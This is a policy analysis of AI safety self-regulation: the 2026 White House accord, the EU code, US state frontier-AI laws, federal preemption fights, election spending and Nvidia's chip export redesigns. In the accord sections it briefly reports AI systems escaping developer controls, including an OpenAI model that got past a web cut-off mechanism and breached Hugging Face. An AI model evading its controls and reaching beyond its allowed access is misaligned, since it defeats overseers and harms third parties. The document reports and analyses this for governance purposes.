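Anthropic publishes a record of its goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for getting past its own safeguards on chemical and biological weapons that would find at least as much as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early, after the company compared its automated system with the results of reward programmes run between April and September. The goal is more specific than anything in the 2023 commitments, but Anthropic itself set it, ran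 the comparison and decided that it had passed.

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. So a company may abandon a written promise and may also hold back without one.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU also has a voluntary code, but it helps companies comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. The Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most powerful models.

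Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, much as the Seoul signatories did. They must also give it to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each model covered, and tell the office about serious incidents. A company can still revise its framework, but it must show the office what it changed. In return, signing gives the company a simpler way to show that it is obeying the Act.

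Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has the Act's legal duties, but it gave up the simpler way to show compliance and must use another. An American company that declines a White House pledge faces no comparable legal duties.

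Under the Act, the Commission had to wait a year before enforcing these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, order changes and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, which for Meta would be about $6 billion based on its 2025 figures. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed delaying the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, by up to 16 months, but it left the start of enforcement for general-purpose models unchanged. Companies could reasonably conclude that European deadlines can move, though a government still has to change the law in public to move them, whereas Anthropic needed only to publish a new version of its policy.

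### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It followed several incidents in which AI systems had escaped their developers' controls, including a July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an OpenAI system. The accord is one page long and commits each company to four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes in full:

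1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls are working.
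4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

Amodei signed for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. All their companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments, and xAI had signed at Seoul.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. This leaves two large AI companies, Microsoft and Amazon, outside the scheme. Not signing doesn't necessarily mean that a company is less careful, since both scored higher than Nvidia on the 2023 commitments.

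Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). "They're going to police themselves," he said, according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

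The accord provides for outside auditors and for regular meetings about standards. It does not commit the companies to inspecting one another, although Musk described the arrangement as companies "grading each other's homework". Such mutual inspection would resemble INPO's inspections of nuclear plants.

### The 2023 and 2026 pledges compared

The accord covers fewer subjects than the 2023 commitments but specifies more about how a company should supervise itself:

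| 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|
| Internal and external red-teaming for major public releases | Monitoring of models during training as well as deployment |
| Sharing information on risks with companies and governments | Regular meetings between signatories to set standards |
| Security for unreleased model weights | No specific promise |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | No specific promise |
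| Labels for AI-generated audio and images | No specific promise |
| Public reports on new models | No specific promise; auditors report to a board committee |
| Research on societal risks | No specific promise |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | No specific promise |
| No specific promise | An internal team to check the controls |
| No specific promise | An external auditor of the controls |
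| No specific promise | A board committee to oversee safety |

Monitoring during training improves on the 2023 red-teaming commitment, which centred on public releases, because an AI system can break into another company's computers before its developer has released it.

The accord is weaker on public disclosure than the 2023 commitments. In 2023 companies promised public reports, which supplied much of the evidence for the 2025 scoring. A similar study of the accord would have far less evidence unless companies chose to publish their audits.

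The 2026 accord is also weaker than the Seoul commitments on what happens if a model turns out to be too dangerous. It requires companies to fix the problems they find but sets no threshold at which they must stop developing or deploying a model.

The two White House texts also differ on legislation. The 2023 text called for "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement", while the accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

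### What the signatories have done since

Deutscher (2026) noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already had several of the accord's practices in place when they signed. That makes it harder to tell what the accord has changed. Controls can also fail. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face, for example, had got past a mechanism meant to cut it off from the web.

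For two months the accord had no public deadlines. On 3 December officials met all six companies (with SpaceX representing xAI) and agreed some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
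| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls, and aim for a first review by an independent board committee |

So in early December it was too soon to say whether Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI or xAI would keep the accord's central promises. But the accord sets deadlines, unlike the 2023 pledge, and these help because a company that has not hired an auditor by January will have missed a specific commitment.

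Anthropic has gone beyond the accord in one respect. The accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development, but on 19 October Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic was already calling for a slower pace, so the accord probably had little to do with this promise.

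### What outsiders still cannot verify

The external auditor is the accord's main advance, but its value depends on details the companies have yet to settle. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two companies could both pass after very different checks.

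The auditor must judge whether the controls are "operating as intended". If the company decides what the controls are intended to do, it could pass with weak controls that work as designed. Responsible Care's audits had a similar weakness. AI auditors could avoid this problem by testing results directly, for example by trying to get a model past its monitoring. That would require deep access, and the accord does not mention embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's).

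It is also unclear who would learn of a failure. The auditor reports to the company's own board committee, and the accord gives the auditor no outside authority to turn to. By contrast, Meta's auditor can go to the attorneys general, and INPO could go to the NRC.

The federal government has its own voluntary process for reviewing advanced models before release, which grew out of an executive order of 2 June. It might have filled some of this gap, but in August Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had declined to publish the framework. A coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to make it public. Without the framework, outsiders can't judge how demanding the government's tests are.

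### Whether voluntary practice prepares the way for law

Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. Wildeford made the best case for this view in 2025, before the accord existed, arguing that good rules are hard to write in advance for a technology few people understand. If companies try a practice voluntarily, legislators can see whether it works before they require it. Airlines adopted many safety practices through their industry associations, and these later became the basis for federal aviation rules.

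Something similar has begun in AI, where some American states have written the idea of a frontier safety policy into law. The dates agreed in December could also give legislators a ready-made list of requirements and some evidence of their cost.

Voluntary practice may have legal force even without new legislation, through negligence claims, though these usually come after the harm. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often considers what similar companies do. If the six signatories all hire external auditors, a developer without one may find it harder to show that it took reasonable care. This could apply to Microsoft and Amazon too, although they didn't sign.

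Wildeford also gives reasons for pessimism. Companies can withdraw from a pledge at any time. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed the promise in 2025, giving competition as one reason. Customs in aviation took decades to become law, while AI can improve enormously in two or three years. Industries usually learn from their accidents, which is a poor method if one accident could be catastrophic.

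A pledge also risks delaying legislation, as in the model by Maxwell and colleagues. Malhotra and colleagues found this effect on officials only when nearly the whole industry took part, so the accord, which Microsoft and Amazon have not joined, may not dissuade Congress from legislating. The accord does seem to suit the White House, though. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), contrasts the accord with the June order and concludes that the administration apparently moved towards lighter regulation even as concern about safety was rising.

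Amodei was more cautious at the signing than Trump. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that he said AI carried "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. On 4 October Trump created a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Its report is due at the start of February 2027, a day or so after the companies' deadline for minimum standards.

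## The industry's part in US state AI laws and the push to override them

California, New York and Illinois have written parts of these voluntary pledges into law since 2025. AI companies helped weaken both of California's bills, but Anthropic supported the one that became law, and Anthropic and OpenAI both backed a stricter law in Illinois. Much of the industry has also pressed the federal government to override state AI laws. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed an override, and the sponsor of the leading federal bill was rewriting it to let stricter state laws remain in force.

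### SB 1047, the California bill that failed

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It addressed the risk that AI models could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example through a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and to some costly modified versions of them.

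The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause serious harm, and it could not release one that posed an "unreasonable risk" of doing so. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations.

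The technology industry lobbied intensely against California's AI safety bill, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) lists OpenAI among the opponents. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from the state. Elon Musk said California should probably pass the bill.

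Anthropic negotiated instead. CoinGeek reports that it objected mainly to letting the state sue a company before any harm had occurred and to creating a new state division to police advanced models. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes the most significant amendment, made at Anthropic's request, which stopped the attorney general from suing until critical harm was imminent or had already happened. The final bill also dropped the new division but still created a nine-member board to approve regulations. Wiener said he had not made every change Anthropic wanted, and the company then gave the bill cautious support.

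The amendment on lawsuits was a loss for safety. Damages after a catastrophe are limited to what the company can pay, and suits over careless practices beforehand would have partly made up for that limit.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. A year later he signed a law with much lighter duties but the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so his objection to regulating by size can't have been decisive on its own.

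### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on their report. The table compares the two bills with what companies had already promised:

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Earlier promise by companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Before training | Updated yearly, if revenue exceeds $500 million | Yes, at Seoul in 2024 |
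| Public report on each new model | No, but a signed statement to the attorney general | Yes | Yes, to the White House in 2023 |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Only to share information about risks |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No, though they promised outside red-teaming |
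| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models that are too dangerous | Yes | No | Yes, at Seoul in 2024 |
| Largest fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | None |

Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 would create a level playing field by turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. The law made their promises to write and publish documents binding, but not their promise to hold back a model that no safeguard could make safe enough.

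Putting a promise into law still adds some obligations. A company can rewrite its safety plan, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the top tier. A fine that size is probably enough to make companies publish a plan, which costs little, but not enough to make them take an expensive precaution described in it.

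SB 53 became weaker as it went through the legislature. In July, the bill proposed yearly outside audits from 2030 and full duties for companies with at least $100 million in revenue, according to *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September, legislators had removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* reports that they raised the threshold partly at the technology industry's request.

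Legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They limited the duty to report stolen code to cases where someone had been physically harmed, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

Even then, trade groups whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI had complained that this kind of regulation would stifle innovation, but Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that this complaint looked weaker after the audits were dropped. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse the bill. Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill.

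### New York and the Illinois audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But New York's governor can negotiate changes before signing a bill, and the law Kathy Hochul signed that December is much closer to California's law.

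Illinois went further than California on audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after it passed the House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to undergo an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in the country. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

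OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. OpenAI told legislators that it would prefer federal rules, but that Illinois, California and New York could lead if their laws were aligned. By then the company already faced much the same rules in California and New York, so the Illinois law would add few obligations apart from the audit.

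The audits check only whether a developer follows its own plan. Scott Wisor, whose group Secure AI helped shape the law, pointed out that a company could do everything in its plan and still release a dangerous model. Responsible Care's audits of chemical firms had the same problem.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its requirements to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's law also starts in January 2027, so for most of 2026 only California had a frontier safety law it could enforce. It is too early to say whether any of the three laws has prevented harm.

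### The push to override state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the federal government exempt companies from state rules on frontier model security if they voluntarily let a federal institute review their models. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Insurance Journal (2025) that "part of the incentive" ought to be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff". This is close to the strategy that Maxwell and colleagues modelled, in which firms offer a modest voluntary step to avoid a stricter law, but OpenAI wanted Congress to rule out the stricter laws.

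Two months later, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill. Companies largely left the lobbying to trade associations such as the Chamber of Commerce, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Some companies also spoke for themselves, including Microsoft, where a vice president warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin probably exaggerates the opposition, because senators who favoured the idea had little reason to back it once it was going to fail. Still, the industry was heavily defeated despite its money and its good access to the White House.

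*Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that by August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules. An attempt to add preemption to that year's defence bill failed in December. Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December.

The order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for leftover money from a federal broadband programme. States were expecting about $21 billion in total, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Unveil Defense Bill Without Spectrum Veto Language, AI Moratorium* (2025).

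A president can't repeal state laws, so the order worked mainly through threats. Several federal agencies were slow to carry it out. The Commerce Department was late with its evaluation of state laws, which held up the Federal Communications Commission. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement only in July 2026, arguing that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, replies that the FTC has no such power.

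Direct pressure worked better in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, had proposed a bill much like California's law, requiring companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one, so the dispute doesn't seem to have hurt him with Republican voters.

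On 20 March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Republican leaders also considered attaching preemption to a package of popular bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, covered discrimination and other harm from AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, rather than catastrophic risk. xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to stop the state from enforcing it, and the Justice Department joined the case against Colorado two weeks later. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement, which mainly requires companies to give people notice. EPIC says the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

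No court had ruled on either challenge when Colorado changed its law, though the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, counts the case as the task force's first win. The state had postponed the original act in 2025, before the executive order or the lawsuits, so its politicians already had doubts. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure to act quickly, since Colorado replaced the act only five weeks after xAI sued, but there is no good evidence that the state would have kept the original law without them.

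A company may not need to win such a case. Check My Ads, a campaign group, argues that a state attorney general with a small budget will hesitate to spend years in court against some of the world's richest companies. The group made this argument about a proposed federal law, but the same reasoning applies to Colorado.

### The FRONTIER Act and its change of direction

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, though states could still regulate its use. In return, large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check them every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

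The line between development and use is hard to draw. Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026) points out that the companies' own safety policies treat training as the stage where most safety work happens. If a state barred chatbots from producing child abuse images, a company could therefore argue that the state was regulating development. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court to get state laws struck down.

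The sponsors split the draft into separate bills and introduced the part on catastrophic risk in July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Its duties increase with a developer's size, and each tier also has the duties of the tier below:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
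| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier |

The top tier would fix the main weakness of the Illinois audits. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the verifier must judge whether the company's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. Developers that break the rules on audits or reporting face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A month-long breach could therefore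 cost $30 million, whereas California caps fines at $1 million per violation.

As introduced, though, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. This clause was aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office collected praise for the bill from nine organisations, none of them an AI developer.

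On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaced this clause with floor preemption, under which weaker state laws give way to the federal rules and stricter ones survive. The outline would also require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement (using AI to develop more capable AI with less and less human work) and have it audited. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. A federal floor is much worse for companies than the original bill, because they would have to accept federal audits while stricter state laws still applied.

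The November elections improved the chances of a bill like this, because Democrats won both houses of Congress. But they will have 56 seats in the Senate, and most bills need 60 votes there. Trump could also veto the bill.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors paid for both sides of a campaign over regulation. They worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. Bloomberg's figures, in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, cover the spending and results of the two main networks. The donors come from election filings and press reports:

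| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Anthropic, which gave about half of the $80 million raised by its main committee |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided when Bloomberg reported | 10 of 17 |

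Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate isn't evidence of greater influence. Its best-known victory was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. It spent $8 million against him, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million to support him.

The victory angered OpenAI's staff so much that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million. One of the network's largest Democratic donors later distanced himself from it. Two other politicians who wrote state AI laws, Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, won seats in the House with Public First's help.

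Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but Donalds then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Committees linked to the network also spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

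Public opinion probably mattered more than either network. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Intercept found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and then largely stopped, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

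A company's position can differ from its leaders' positions. Brockman gave his own money to a group that opposes most state rules, while OpenAI supported the Illinois law. Anthropic gave company money and supported stricter rules more consistently, and its chief executive has published his own principles for federal legislation. Meta set up a separate super PAC for California. xAI has mostly opposed state rules since it sued Colorado, although Musk had supported SB 1047.

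### Does the industry have a point?

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the group's assumptions about adoption, and readers can learn little from it about the cost of complying with different laws.

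The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Some of these laws conflict. The group's president, Matt Schruers, gives the example of rules that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do so. Small firms may find such conflicts especially expensive, and some might withdraw from a state rather than deal with them. These points appear in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

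The argument is much weaker for frontier safety laws. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that a developer can comply with all three by following the strictest version of each rule. Legislators estimate that these states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so their laws are already, in effect, a national standard.

A better argument for federal law is that a cyberattack or an engineered disease would not stop at a state border. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks. This is a reason for Congress to pass strong rules, but it doesn't justify blocking state laws before Congress has done so. Fiefia argued that the proposed three-year freeze is too long given how quickly AI changes.

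The thresholds in these laws are evidence against a common criticism of AI regulation, that large companies want rules their small rivals can't afford. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The main duties in SB 53 and the Illinois law apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act requires audits only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under any of these provisions. In California, the industry helped to get a higher threshold rather than lobbying for a lower one that would have covered more small firms.

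A more plausible worry is that the rules favour some large developers over others. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety policies and published reports on their models, so laws requiring both cost them less than they cost a large rival that had done neither. Supporting such laws may therefore have been good business for both companies. Much of the laws' purpose is to force careless developers to catch up, so this advantage doesn't make the laws bad.

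### What the lobbying changed

Lobbying has most clearly affected the wording of bills. Wiener openly amended SB 1047 to meet Anthropic's concerns, and reporters traced SB 53's higher revenue threshold partly to industry requests.

It is less clear why legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53. They removed it while companies were fighting the bill, but the committee that proposed the audits had already delayed their start until 2030 because there were too few qualified auditors. Some legislators may have dropped the requirement for that reason. The cause of Newsom's veto is also uncertain. It came after heavy lobbying, but he also strongly supported AI companies' place in California's economy and published his own reasons for the veto.

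Companies were less successful when they tried to stop states from regulating at all. The Senate rejected the moratorium they sought, and Illinois kept its audits despite TechNet's objections. In May 2026, the computer industry's trade group asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

Delay may still have greatly benefited the industry. SB 1047 would have required independent audits of the largest developers from January 2026. Illinois will now be the first state to require them every year, starting in January 2028.

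## Nvidia and US limits on chip sales to China

Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers use, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China. Nvidia responded lawfully, by designing weaker chips that fell just below each limit and by lobbying for looser limits. Both worked for a time, but by early December 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping its best permitted data-centre chip to China, and Congress was close to passing tighter controls.

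### Why the United States restricts AI chips

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations. Developers divide the work among thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so the speed of training depends on the links between chips as well as the chips themselves. A developer with slower chips can compensate by buying more of them, but only if manufacturers can produce enough.

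The Commerce Department justified the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), by saying that China was using advanced computing to plan military operations, design nuclear weapons and missiles, and monitor its citizens. Exporters would need a licence to send the fastest chips to China, and the bureau would normally refuse one. The rule was meant to limit a rival's military power. The argument that it also gives American AI developers time to be careful became prominent later.

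Nvidia earns revenue when it sells a chip to China, but any military harm that results falls on the United States and its allies, making that harm an externality.

### How Nvidia designed chips to fit the rules

The 2022 rule covered chips that had both a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800.

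Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second, which gives it a processing score of 4,992, and its link speed is exactly 600 GB/s, so the rule covered it. But Nvidia had to get below only one of the thresholds, so it made the A800, with the same processing score and a link speed of 400 GB/s. It made the H800 in the same way from the H100, a newer chip more than three times as fast as the A100.

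| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025; permitted again from July 2025 |

The slower links inconvenienced Chinese developers but did not stop them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s.

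The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap. According to the law-firm summary in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the bureau replaced link speed with performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip now came under the controls if it had:

- a score of at least 4,800
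- a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

A score of 2,400 is equivalent to 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second (Chiao, 2023, *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*). Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion, which gives it a score of 2,368. Dividing that score by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. The H20 therefore narrowly avoids all three tests.

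The 2023 rule no longer limited link speed, and US rules had never limited memory speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 fast links and faster memory than the H100. The H20 was poor for training but good for inference (running a finished model), which often depends on memory speed. In April 2025 the government blocked the H20 and limited memory speed to 1,400 GB/s. Nvidia then designed the RTX6000D, which reads memory at 1,398 GB/s, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Latest AI Chip For China Finds Few Takers*.

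These redesigns let Nvidia keep selling chips to China in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that China legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its own 910B chips. The limits still had some effect, since a million H20s have about as much processing power as 150,000 H100s.

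### The H20 ban and its reversal

The Trump administration lifted the H20 ban in July 2025, three months after imposing it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to keep Chinese firms "addicted" to American technology. In August the White House announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China.

A payment gives the government a financial interest in approving chip sales that it had restricted for security reasons, without making the chips any less useful to China's military.

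Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying the H20, citing security concerns. Nvidia halted production, leaving about 700,000 chips idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. In September, Beijing also ordered ByteDance and Alibaba to cancel their orders for the RTX6000D.

### The H200 decision and what reached China

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. The formal rule followed in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the rule's main conditions: independent testing in the United States, checks on buyers, no loss of supply to American customers, and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold for use in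 the United States.

The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, but none had shipped. Tencent had approval to buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies.

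Beijing was again the main obstacle, as it wanted companies to use Chinese chips. Chinese officials also reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities, because the H200s had to pass through the United States so that Washington could collect its 25%. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

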